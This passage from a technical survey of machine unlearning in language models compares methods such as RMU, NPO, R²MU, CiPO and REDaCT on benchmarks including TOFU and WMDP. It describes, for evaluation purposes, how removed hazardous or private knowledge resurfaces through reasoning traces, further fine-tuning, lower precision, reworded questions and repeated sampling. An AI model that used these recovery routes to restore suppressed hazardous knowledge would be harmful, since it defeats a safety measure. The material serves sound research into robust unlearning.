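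The output stage adds a bias to each score and replaces negative results with zero. If the presence of B raises B's score from 0 to 0.4 and the bias is −0.5, the output is zero whether or not B is present. With a bias of 0, the outputs are 0.4 when B is present and 0 when it is absent, so the network can detect B again. In 100 such networks, restoring the old bias raised the detection measure from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing. The signal had been hidden below the threshold, which was almost the only possible outcome because the compression stage was frozen.

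When that stage could change too, the length of B's contribution fell from 0.2 to 0.002, and restoring the bias no longer helped. Training on the other 15 outputs caused most of this. That training alone had nearly the same effect, but it had no effect when B was absent from the inputs. B had been interfering with the other features, so reducing its contribution let the network reconstruct them better.

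This suggests that retain training can sometimes erase a target as well as protect other knowledge. Even then, a flexible classifier could detect B with a score of 0.72, though a little noise lowered the score to chance. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that the target was deleted. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models behave the same way.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used two-layer networks that learn logical rules, such as "true if these four inputs are all on". Each rule appears as a visible pattern in the weights. The table compares three ways to make a network forget one rule. A distance of 0 means the pattern is unchanged, and 1 means it is perpendicular to the original. The last two columns show how often the forgotten rule came back within 60 passes of further training.

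| Method | Distance from the original pattern | Came back after training on other rules only | Came back after training on all rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 46% | 100% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation into a new network | 1.013 | 0% | 0% |

With task vectors, further training moved the weights almost exactly back along the path that unlearning had taken, even when the data didn't include the forgotten rule. Gradient ascent gave similar results. For distillation, the recovery results are better evidence than the distance that the rule was removed, because two networks with different random starts can store the same rule in different neurons. But when the researchers trained only on the forgotten rule, all three kinds of network relearned it quickly.

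### Patching the unlearned model into the original

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) test what an unlearned model still computes by inserting its activations into the original model, one layer at a time, at the positions where the model predicts the answer. The original model can still decode these activations, so if it produces the answer, they must contain enough information to support it.

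Some answers are partly guessable, so the researchers first make the same swap with the retrained model. Let $D^R_\ell$ be the fall in the answer's average log-probability when layer $\ell$ comes from the retrained model, and $D^U_\ell$ the fall when it comes from the unlearned one. The unlearning depth score is

$$\text{UDS}=\frac{\sum_\ell D^R_\ell\cdot\min\!\big(1,\max(0,\,D^U_\ell/D^R_\ell)\big)}{\sum_\ell D^R_\ell},$$

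summed over layers where $D^R_\ell$ exceeds 0.05. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it has gone as completely as in the retrained model.

In a model trained with DPO to refuse a question whose answer is "historical fiction", the two falls at layer 13 were 1.30 and 0.30, so unlearning had removed only 23 percent of the knowledge there. The score over all layers was 0.21. Measured with the logit lens, which decodes activations with a fixed matrix, the erasure was 0.80. Unlearning had changed the activations so that this matrix could no longer decode them, but the original model's later layers still could.

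Lee, Kim and Jo also tested how well each measure separates models trained on the forget set from models that weren't. Their score reached 0.971, where 0.5 is chance, and the logit lens reached 0.927. A common measure of how similarly two models arrange their activations reached only 0.648, which is strong evidence against using this kind of similarity to judge erasure.

The next table gives scores for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's 10 percent task. The membership score shows how closely membership inference results match those of the retrained model, where 1 is a perfect match.

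| Method | Depth score | Membership score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| AltPO | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| NPO | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| GradDiff | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Plain refusals | 0.25 | 0.00 |

A depth score of 0.77 best separated models that had the knowledge from models that didn't, and only UNDIAL and AltPO pass that threshold. But the researchers chose each method's settings without considering depth. When they did consider it, NPO's score rose by 0.20 and it passed too, so a method's depth depends heavily on its settings. The score also doesn't distinguish thorough forgetting from damage, because it is capped at 1.

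### Which approaches remove knowledge

Plain refusal training makes the shallowest changes. In one model, it erased a fair amount for yes-or-no questions (0.62) but almost nothing for names, titles and other facts (below 0.05). GradDiff and DPO mostly changed coefficients in late layers in the 2024 experiments, yet both have moderate depth scores on TOFU. The results may differ because the 2024 experiments used concepts from pretraining, while TOFU uses facts from recent fine-tuning, which are easier to remove.

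RMU disturbs earlier layers by design but scores 0.67, so disturbing them doesn't guarantee removal. The position of the change still matters. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) found that edits at layer 30 left the forgotten facts readable inside the model, while edits at layer 2 damaged other languages. Edits at layers 9 and 16 cut the readable share to 1–2 percent. These measurements used the logit lens, so they may overstate the erasure. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes another method that acts on the middle of the network and shifts activations most about 60 percent of the way through each of three models.

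PISCES changes the stored value vectors directly, and distillation from random weights replaces the whole network. Prompts and filters leave everything in storage.

Even a high depth score doesn't prove that the weights have lost a fact. Unlearning could set the coefficient for Montenegro's genre to zero and leave the value vector alone. No activation would then contain the genre, and the score would be 1, but a small change to the coefficient could bring the fact back. One result suggests that this isn't usual on TOFU. One pass of further training on the forget set changed the depth scores of the models that counted as unlearned about as much as it changed the retrained model's score.

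Swapping weights instead of activations would test this directly. Researchers could put the unlearned model's value vectors into the original model, leave everything else unchanged, and ask for the genre, then repeat the test with the retrained model's value vectors. If the original model still answers with the unlearned vectors but fails with the retrained ones, the unlearned vectors still hold the fact. If it fails with both, unlearning has probably removed the fact from the value vectors. If it answers with both, the fact is stored elsewhere, and the next step is to swap the keys and the attention weights. All three models would need to share most of their training, because weights from independently trained networks aren't interchangeable. The test would therefore work for TOFU but not for knowledge from early pretraining.

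## Models that reason step by step and models that see images

Researchers designed most unlearning methods for models that reply with short text. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and many also accept images. Both abilities give a model another way to reveal knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

A reasoning model works through a question in a written trace before giving a separate final answer. If an unlearned model is asked about Carmen Montenegro's genre, it might recall in the trace that she writes historical fiction and then answer "I don't know". Anyone who can read the trace still learns the fact. The trace is also part of the input for the final answer, so the model can use facts recalled there to work out a fact it no longer states directly.

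Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, show that a model trained to withhold information in its answers can still leak it in its reasoning traces. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion weights, to refuse questions about certain real people, and applied the loss only to the final answers. Answer accuracy on those people fell from 80 to 5 percent, but a score for leakage in the traces fell only from 0.79 to 0.64.

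### RMU applied to reasoning

In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to the same model. RMU pushes activations on hazardous text toward a random vector. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to check the traces the model generated for WMDP questions. A trace counted as clean only if it was irrelevant to the question. It failed if it added related knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one.

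After RMU, answer accuracy was close to chance, but 19.7 percent of the traces still failed. Two simple fixes hardly helped. Making the model start with an empty reasoning section lowered the figure to 18.9 percent, and penalizing words such as "wait" and "but", which often introduce a new step, lowered it to 19.6 percent.

Their remedy, R²MU, applies RMU to the reasoning as well. It splits each forget-set text into $N$ pieces and has the model write a trace $r_i$ about each. A second new term protects reasoning by holding activations steady on a set of worked mathematics problems, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{math}}$:

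$$L=L_{\text{RMU}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|h_\theta(r_i)-c\,u\|^2\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{math}}}\big[\|h_\theta(r)-h_0(r)\|^2\big].$$

The table gives percentages for the 8-billion-weight model. The reasoning score averages two sets of mathematics problems and one of difficult science questions.

| Method | WMDP answers correct | Traces that fail | Reasoning | MMLU |
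|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.8 | 72.5 | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| RMU | 30.7 | 19.7 | 49.5 | 46.0 |
| R²MU without the mathematics term | 32.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| R²MU | 30.9 | 1.0 | 52.6 | 46.4 |

Without the mathematics term, the model couldn't solve any of the reasoning problems. On a 14-billion-weight model, RMU lowered the reasoning score from 65.7 to 48.9 percent, while R²MU lowered it only to 63.0. The 8-billion-weight model lost about 7 points on MMLU with either method.

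### Reasoning collapse

A trace full of gibberish would also count as clean in this test. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) found that R²MU often produces such traces. It used R-TOFU, a 2025 benchmark that adds a reasoning trace to each TOFU question. After R²MU, the model's reasoning collapsed on 95 to 100 percent of questions about the forgotten authors. In a collapse, the trace turns into repetitive or incoherent text (one trace contained a run of 1,000 full stops), and the model often never reaches an answer.

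A likely cause is that each word of the trace becomes input for the next, so an error at one step can spread to everything after it, including the marker that ends the reasoning. A measurement published with the 2026 distillation method *GUARD* (unrelated to the run-time method of the same name) supports this. R²MU changed the model's predictions at the end of the trace and the start of the answer, well beyond the text it targets.

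R-TOFU's scoring can reward collapse because it gives credit for any text that differs from the true trace. On the 10 percent task, R²MU's collapsed traces got more credit than coherent refusals for 96 percent of the questions, although neither revealed any forgotten facts. Maccoby and Wang therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the forgetting instead.

The model released with R-TOFU is also a problem. Li and colleagues found that it solved none of the school mathematics problems in a standard test, so they trained their own version, which solved 62 percent. Maccoby and Wang used the released model for their main results. But R²MU also caused collapse in 91 percent of the non-leaking responses from a Qwen model they trained themselves, so the released model's damage can't fully explain the collapse.

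### Replacing the trace

CiPO trains the model on a different line of reasoning. The original model first generates a false answer to each forget-set question, then a reasoning trace that leads to it. After some ordinary training on these examples, the current model answers the forget-set questions again in each of several rounds, and a preference loss favors the false answer and its trace over the new response. Forgetting was much weaker without these fresh responses.

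In a test of 260 questions about real people, the model was meant to forget the answers to half. CiPO cut accuracy on that half from 80 to 32 percent and leakage in the reasoning traces from 0.79 to 0.44. Accuracy on the other half rose from 79 to 81 percent. The model still answered about a third of the questions it was meant to forget correctly, although Li and colleagues describe the knowledge as completely removed. CiPO also trains the model to support a false claim about a real person with a fluent argument, which could make the claim more convincing.

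GUARD teaches the model to express uncertainty instead:

1. The original model writes a trace and an answer for each forget-set question, and another language model rewrites them. The new trace ends in uncertainty and the new answer is a refusal.
2. Training finds a short sequence of vectors that, when added to the prompt, makes the unchanged model respond this way. On retained questions, the model should still respond as usual.
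3. Distillation trains the model to behave the same way without the added vectors.

In the second step, the loss is averaged separately over the trace and the answer, and the two averages are weighted equally. If the trace had 300 tokens and the answer 30, an ordinary average over all tokens would give the answer only about 9 percent of the weight.

On R-TOFU's 5 percent task, GUARD scored 0.84 for forgetting in answers and 0.62 for forgetting in traces, compared with 0.15 and 0.01 before unlearning. The trace score may be too low because R-TOFU penalizes a harmless opening that resembles the original one. On a separate score for coherent responses without invented facts, GUARD got 0.85 and R²MU got 0.02. On three reasoning tests, GUARD scored 0.47, compared with 0.48 for the original model and 0.39 for R²MU.

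### Correcting the trace at run time

REDaCT leaves the weights alone. A small classifier checks each sentence of a finished trace for forgotten facts. At the first leak, the system deletes the rest of the trace, inserts 16 learned vectors and lets the model continue from there. The loss for learning these vectors is

$$L=L_{\text{refusal}}+\max(0,\;5-L_{\text{leak}})+\max(0,\;L_{\text{other}}-1).$$

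Each term uses the prediction loss on a possible continuation of the trace: a refusal, the original leaking text, or a passage from a trace about a retained author. Training makes the refusal more likely and the leaking text less likely, but the leak term has no effect once its loss exceeds 5. The last term keeps ordinary reasoning text from becoming too improbable. Collapse became more common when Maccoby and Wang relaxed this term.

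REDaCT produced a coherent refusal to every forget-set question on the main model. It kept forgotten facts out of the answers to new questions that combined several of them. It increased response time by 5.9 percent for questions about forgotten authors and 0.8 percent for questions about others. However, the provider has to hide the reasoning until the check finishes, and like other run-time methods, REDaCT doesn't protect released weights.

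The next table shows results from three studies on R-TOFU's 10 percent task, all with versions of the 8-billion-weight model. Higher forgetting scores are better, and the utility before unlearning is in brackets.

| Study | Method | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in traces | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | CiPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.66 (0.72) |
| Li and colleagues | R²MU | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.52 (0.72) |
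| *GUARD* | GUARD | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.72 (0.72) |
| *GUARD* | R²MU | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.60 (0.72) |
| Maccoby and Wang | REDaCT | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 (0.79) |
| Maccoby and Wang | R²MU | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 (0.79) |

R²MU's trace score ranges from 0.57 to 1.00 across the studies, so the scores in the table can't be used to rank CiPO, GUARD and REDaCT against one another. The studies used different versions of the model, and Maccoby and Wang also scored forgetting differently. Within each study, the newer method preserved more utility than R²MU but produced slightly or considerably less forgetting in the traces.

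CiPO also preserved most of the model's mathematical ability on this task, with accuracy on school math problems falling from 62 to 59 percent. Maccoby and Wang report no mathematics test for REDaCT, but its classifier never interrupted the model's reasoning about retained authors on this task.

### Recognizing a person and knowing about them

An image-and-text model converts a picture into vectors that enter the language model together with the question. To say where the person in a photo was born, the model has to recognize the face and then recall the birthplace. Unlearning can break the link between the face and the facts while leaving the facts available to anyone who types the name.

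*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that tests both routes, with half the questions including a picture and half using only text. It covers 500 fictional people with computer-generated faces, plus 153 real celebrities to check for side effects. The model first learns about the fictional people through fine-tuning, then has to forget 5, 10 or 15 percent of them. A further test set shows the same faces in new poses and rewords the questions.

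Early results were poor. On the 5 percent task, gradient ascent lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's multiple-choice accuracy almost equally on the people to forget (from 51.7 to 44.4 percent) and the people to keep (from 46.1 to 39.1 percent). Gradient ascent on text alone caused more forgetting in written answers but less in multiple-choice questions with pictures, so developers can't rely on text-only unlearning to cover images.

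### Suppressing attention values

*SIEVE* (Goh, Cap and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which the model must forget some facts about a person, such as their profession, and keep others, such as their hobbies. Each attention head computes $PV$, where $P$ determines how much each position contributes and the value vectors in $V$ hold the content. SIEVE pushes the value vectors toward zero on forget-set examples and keeps them close to the original model's on retain-set examples. It also uses GradDiff's two losses.

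In tests with pictures, SIEVE cut LLaVA's accuracy on the facts to forget from 69.7 to 20.1 percent, while accuracy on the facts to keep fell only from 43.8 to 39.2 percent. Both forget losses were necessary. Accuracy on the facts to forget was still 57.4 percent without value suppression and 64.4 percent without gradient ascent.

But on new poses and reworded questions, accuracy fell only from 50.2 to 44.4 percent, so most of the forgetting was specific to the training examples. Forgetting generalized better on Qwen2-VL, where accuracy on the new versions fell from 45.6 to 28.0 percent.

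The task conflicts with the method because the same picture appears in both sets. If the picture comes before the question, as it usually does, its value vectors can't depend on the question. One loss then pushes these vectors toward zero while the other holds them in place, so any selectivity has to come from later positions.

### What changes when each method gets its own settings

In October 2026, Chew and colleagues compared nine methods on 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. They tested the models on pictures and questions that were not in the training data, and scored each method by average accuracy on retained material minus average accuracy on forgotten material.

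Changing only the learning rate could reverse a ranking. At a rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU clearly beat KL minimization (gradient ascent with a KL retain loss), which appeared to do nothing. At $5\times10^{-5}$, KL minimization did much better than RMU. Most earlier benchmarks for these models used the same settings for every method, so their rankings may partly reflect which method those settings suited.

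The researchers then tuned the settings of each method separately. GradDiff came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL-8B, behind an older method called SCRUB. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy in percent for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Method | Forgotten, with picture | Forgotten, name only | Retained, with picture | Retained, name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.8 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 85.3 |
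| SCRUB | 3.1 | 41.2 | 84.1 | 87.0 |
| GradDiff | 13.9 | 31.1 | 56.7 | 68.1 |
| RMU | 2.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 85.3 |
| MANU | 49.7 | 35.6 | 76.3 | 65.1 |
| NPO | 68.6 | 66.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 |

The split was clearest with RMU, where the model failed on almost every picture but still answered nearly every question correctly when the same subjects were named. That might be enough to stop a chatbot from identifying strangers in photos, but not to satisfy a request to delete someone's data. The 2.5 percent accuracy on pictures is also well below what guessing among a few options would give, so the model probably stopped giving usable answers to them.

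MANU prunes neurons in the feed-forward layers of image-and-text models. It had outperformed GradDiff on MLLMU-Bench, but in this comparison it ranked only fifth on Qwen and sixth on LLaVA.

Despite its success, GradDiff caused the largest drop in LLaVA's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about retained pictures, from 72.3 to 48.5 percent. On written answers about retained pictures, the score rose from 13.3 to 34.2, probably because GradDiff's retain loss taught the model the expected answers. The overall score counts that improvement as better retention, which favors methods that train on correct answers. The search for settings may also have missed good ones, since KL minimization left Qwen's accuracy on forgotten pictures at 88.8 percent even after tuning.

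## How the methods compare on selectivity and capability cost

With image-and-text models, changing the learning rate reversed the ranking of two methods. Rankings on text-only models change about as easily. They also depend on the question format, which scores go into the average, the base model and how many answers a tester samples.

### Twelve methods on hazardous biology

In October 2025, Fan and colleagues used twelve methods to remove the hazardous biology knowledge covered by WMDP from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Five methods lower the probability of unwanted text (GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and two versions of NPO hardened against later training). Four disrupt the model's activations (RMU, RMU with LAT, representation rerouting and TAR). The other three (DPO, IDK with answer preservation, and ELM) train the model to refuse or to answer as a novice would.

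They measured forgetting using the usual multiple-choice accuracy and a second model that judged whether the model's written answers implied the original model's answers. They also tested general ability in both formats, using MMLU, TruthfulQA and MathQA for multiple choice, and IFEval (following explicit instructions) and GSM8K (school arithmetic) for written answers.

Methods that lower the probability of the targeted content generally caused the most forgetting on both multiple-choice questions and written answers. Refusal-type methods looked much weaker on multiple choice, but their results on written answers varied widely, and DPO did best among them.

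How much NPO damaged general ability also depended on the test format. It did about as little damage as RMU on the multiple-choice tests but scored far lower on IFEval and GSM8K. An arithmetic solution may take a hundred tokens, and one bad token can ruin the rest. Fan and colleagues trace the damage to collapsed logits. DPO showed the opposite pattern. Its MMLU score was no better than those of the probability-lowering methods, but the DPO-trained model followed instructions and did arithmetic about as well as the original model.

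On the average of all measures, activation methods ranked first (the best was RMU), refusal-type methods second (the best was DPO) and probability-lowering methods last (the best was SimNPO). A developer who cares mainly about forgetting could reasonably prefer probability-lowering methods.

The ranking of methods within a group may not carry over to another benchmark. IDK with answer preservation lost much more general ability than DPO here, but *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* reports the opposite on TOFU's 10 percent task with Llama-3.1-8B. Utility there was 73 percent for IDK with answer preservation and 20 percent for DPO, with nearly equal forgetting. Answer preservation probably helps more on TOFU because the forgotten and retained questions look alike. But Tiwary and colleagues rated DPO's retained performance on the same task as adequate, so the settings must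 matter too.

Another change of format suggests that low multiple-choice scores can overstate forgetting. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that researchers at Anthropic tested 23 unlearned models on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts instead of asking for a letter. Fourteen of the models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. The methods with the lowest multiple-choice scores seemed to work by letting cybersecurity text disrupt the model's computation, much like the trigger words that Dang and colleagues found with RMU.

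### Which methods survive which kind of training

Fan and colleagues also trained the unlearned models further, either on part of the forget set or on unrelated tasks such as arithmetic and film reviews. Training on the forget set restored more of the knowledge. Excluding versions hardened against relearning, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted this training better than the activation and refusal-type methods. After unrelated training the order could reverse, and RMU's forgetting, as measured by multiple-choice questions, held up better than NPO's.

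A company whose customers fine-tune its model for their own purposes might therefore prefer RMU, and one worried about people deliberately recovering the unlearned knowledge might prefer NPO. But some of the resistance of the probability-lowering methods may just come from damage to the model. Fan and colleagues suggest this for adversarial prompts, since a model that often writes incoherently is also less likely to reveal anything.

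Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate recovery as well as forgetting. In a test from the LessWrong post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, training on school arithmetic raised the WMDP accuracy of models unlearned with five of six methods. Only 40 to 47 percent of the recovered answers looked genuine. The rest came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text.

### How one overall score picks the winner

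*OpenUnlearning* brings together 13 methods, 16 evaluations and more than 450 public model checkpoints. It also tests whether the metrics are faithful and robust. A metric is faithful if it separates models that trained on the material from models that didn't, and robust if it remains reliable after changes such as brief retraining or storing the weights at lower precision. Lee, Kim and Jo checked their depth score for faithfulness.

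Even with good metrics, someone has to combine them. A common choice is the harmonic mean of the $n$ scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$:

$$H=\frac{n}{\sum_i 1/s_i}.$$

Here are two invented methods, with higher scores better throughout.

| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
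| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Method A scores higher than Method B on the ordinary mean. B scores higher on the harmonic mean because A's privacy score of 0.20 contributes 5 of the 7.36 in the denominator, which is the sum of the reciprocals of A's scores. Without the privacy score, A leads by a wide margin. Leaving it out is defensible when the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge, but for a deletion request it would ignore A's low privacy score, which is the reason B ranks higher.

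The same thing happens with real scores. In Lee, Kim and Jo's results, UNDIAL had the best depth score of eight methods (0.87) but a membership score of only 0.09, so it ranks seventh by the harmonic mean of the two.

Counting one quality several times in a combined score also gives it more weight. The adversarial score in *BLADE* (2026) is the harmonic mean of utility and three measures of forgetting. A model with a utility of 0.5 and no leakage would score 0.80, compared with 0.67 if forgetting counted only once. On TOFU, BLADE and PDU were the only methods in that comparison to keep the probability of forgotten answers at or below 0.01 on all three tasks while maintaining utility. As Lu and colleagues argue, though, the lowest possible probability isn't always the right target.

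### Comparing whole ranges of settings

In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk ran PINT and six older methods at about 2,400 settings in total, rather than choosing one checkpoint per method. On each benchmark, every method used the same model, data and training length. For each method, they plotted the best utility at every level of forgetting and measured the area under the curve. The area is 1 if a method reaches the target with no loss of utility. For example, if one setting gets halfway to the target with no loss of utility, and another reaches the target but keeps only 80 percent of utility, the area is $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.8=0.9$.

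PINT, the researchers' own method, averaged 0.95, modestly ahead of the best older method at 0.90. The loss of utility depends on what the model has to forget. On the BBC news articles in MUSE, no method could bring the model's answers down to the retrained model's level without losing at least a third of its utility. Stopping word-for-word recitation reduced utility much less. At the retrained model's level of recitation, PINT kept 91 percent of utility, gradient ascent 83 percent and RMU 68 percent.

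Their most direct test of selectivity used 1,024 fictional people, each with an occupation and a university major. The models had to forget the occupations of 256 people and keep the majors. PINT and RMU both brought accuracy on occupations close to guessing. Accuracy on the majors fell from 99 to 19 percent with RMU, but only to 97 percent with PINT, and Shkabrii and colleagues couldn't close the gap by tuning RMU's layers and settings. (On a 70-billion-weight Llama model, PINT cut cybersecurity accuracy from 53.0 to 27.6 percent and MMLU by only 0.2 points, but they didn't report the other methods at that size.)

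### Reworded questions and repeated sampling

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on one TOFU-trained Llama model with 3 billion weights. Two of the methods, in-context unlearning and a learned prompt, leave the weights unchanged, and their forget quality dropped to nearly zero on the larger forget sets. Several of the other four (NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO) reached a forget quality above 0.91, but 72.8 to 84.3 percent of their responses to reworded questions still leaked information from the forget set, compared with 87.5 percent for the model before unlearning.

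The gap is striking, but the measurement is rough. It covers 40 questions about two authors, and a response counts as a leak if an automated judge scores it above 0.2 out of 1. When the researchers checked ten responses by hand, they agreed with the judge on seven.

Most benchmarks let the model give only its single most probable answer, while real chatbots usually sample. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the worst of $k$ sampled answers. If $S_j$ is the leakage score of the $j$-th answer, from 0 to 1, then

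$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\Big].$$

To estimate this, they draw $n\ge k$ answers and average over every possible group of $k$. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, and $c$ of the $n$ leak, the estimate is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If 2 of 200 answers leak, the estimated probability of at least one leak is 0.01 for one answer ($k=1$) and 0.54 for 64 answers ($k=64$).

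Leakage rose sharply with $k$ for almost every method on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, but the ranking of the methods mostly stayed the same. Ordinary tests may therefore rank methods reasonably well even though they overstate how much each one has removed.

One example shows why the retrained model is a useful baseline. After NPO, a model answered a question about a new bus route with nonsense, but at least one of 64 samples gave the right number, 669. The retrained model also produced 669 in its samples. The question includes the number of the route being replaced, 666, so 669 may be a lucky guess.

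Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose RULE, which samples answers during training and adds the worst leaks to the forget set. On TOFU, it kept leakage near zero even with 128 samples per question.

### Questions that take several steps

A model that refuses to give someone's nationality may still name the continent their country is on. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such indirect questions in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. The questions have six logical structures, including one where the model chains two facts and another where it rules out alternatives. They define forget quality as the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removed, so 100 percent means that no correct answers remain. TOFU uses the same term for a p-value.

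The comparison covers six methods on three models. PALU flattens the distribution over only the top candidate tokens, and attention shifting reduces the model's attention to important words in the forget set. The table gives some of the forget-quality scores in percent.

| Method | Direct questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Ruling out alternatives, Llama-3.1-8B | Direct questions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
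| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 33.3 | 17.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 31.4 | 58.9 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 34.9 | 69.0 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 78.6 | 61.9 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 81.3 | 50.7 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | 71.0 | 16.1 |

On Llama, the three methods that did best on direct questions did worst on elimination. Gradient ascent ranked first on direct questions with Llama but second to last with Qwen, so a method's results on one model are not a safe guide to its results on another.

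A method can also get a high unlearning score on multi-step questions by damaging the model's reasoning rather than making it forget. PALU halved Llama's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks, while RMU kept 99 percent of the original score. No method combined strong forgetting, resistance to recovery and intact reasoning.

The benchmark's results also differ from the twelve-method study's on storing weights at lower precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run. On WMDP, lower precision hardly changed the forgetting from NPO and related methods. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, it brought back 82 percent of the direct answers that NPO had removed from Llama. The difference may come from what was being unlearned, because Fan and colleagues found that the removal of hazardous knowledge generally survived lower precision better than the removal of particular texts.

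### The approaches side by side

The next table combines these comparisons with results from separate studies of each approach. A dash marks a cell with no comparable evidence. Shkabrii and colleagues measured the times, each for one training run of Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology set with two A100 graphics cards. The other entries come from different models and tests, so they support only rough comparisons.

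| Approach | Forgetting | Selectivity | Capability cost | Compute | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, GradDiff | Strong, often to the point of collapse | Poor without a carefully built retain set | High | 10 and 21 minutes | Forget set, plus a retain set for GradDiff |
| NPO, SimNPO | Strong | Often damages related facts | Larger in written tasks than in multiple choice | 32 and 22 minutes | Forget and retain sets |
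| Refusals and new answers | Better in written answers than in multiple choice | Refusals can spread to similar questions | Ranges from slight to severe | About the same as GradDiff on TOFU | Forget and retain sets, usually with replacement answers |
| RMU | Strong for whole subjects, weak for short lists of facts | Poor close to the target | Low on most tests | 13 minutes | Documents on the subject and general text |
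| PINT | Strong | Good in its one direct test | Low, except on news facts | 24 minutes | Forget and retain sets |
| Editing located features (PISCES) | Strong where clear features exist | Best of five methods in its own study | Usually low | – | A trained autoencoder and a named concept |
| Task vectors | Moderate, varies by model | Poor for facts shared between documents | – | – | Forget set |
| Curvature-based steps (K-FADE) | Strong | – | Low | – | Forget and retain sets |
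| Distillation into a new or damaged network | Limited by the teacher, but longer-lasting | No better than the teacher | Low in small models, high in Gemma | A large share of retraining | Much of the training data |
| Prompts, filters and other run-time controls | Limited by the detector, if there is one | Depends on false alarms | Low for questions the system doesn't flag | Little or no training, but extra work per answer | A description or examples of the target |

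A single run uses only a small part of the total compute. Testing the 2,400 settings took about 2,000 GPU-hours, and a developer who can't predict the right setting also has to search for it.

The table doesn't show how long forgetting lasts. Methods that act on chosen layers may make it last longer. In one test in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, a Qwen model scored 64.8 percent on biology before unlearning and 38.9 percent after unlearning with gradient ascent. Another 25 steps of training raised its score to 61.0 percent. After the same training, the model unlearned with LOCUS, the paper's own method, scored 44.5 percent.

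### What a fair comparison requires

All methods should start from the same checkpoint, use the same data and get an equally thorough search for good settings. Researchers then need a rule for choosing among those settings. A minimum utility, such as the 95 percent that Xiao and colleagues required, is easy to apply. But the method that does best under that limit may do worse than others when a developer will accept more damage, and only the full curve of forgetting against utility shows this.

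The utility test must not overlap with the training data. TOFU's test does overlap, which raised the scores of some models unlearned with NPO and UNDIAL above the original model's, so Shkabrii and colleagues counted any such score as 100 percent. A fair test also needs both written and multiple-choice tasks, and questions about facts closely related to the target.

In recovery tests, the retrained model should go through the same rewording, sampling or further training as the unlearned one. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues found that some tests teach the model substantial new information, which can make successful unlearning look like a failure. If an unlearned model rises from 25 to 60 percent after further training and the retrained model also reaches 60, the training taught the answers. If the retrained model reaches only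 30, most of the knowledge was probably still in the unlearned model. WMDP has no retrained model, so its users need another control, such as further training on text that doesn't contain the answers.

Researchers should also report the scores separately. Xu and colleagues propose setting limits in advance on the target's remaining influence, the loss of general ability and the change to unrelated behavior. A method passes only if it meets all three. This prevents an excellent forgetting score from making up for a broken model, which could happen if the scores were averaged.

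None of the comparisons by Fan, Shkabrii, Gupta, Qian and their colleagues includes PISCES or distillation into a new network, so the evidence that these two methods are more selective or more durable still comes mainly from the researchers who developed them.
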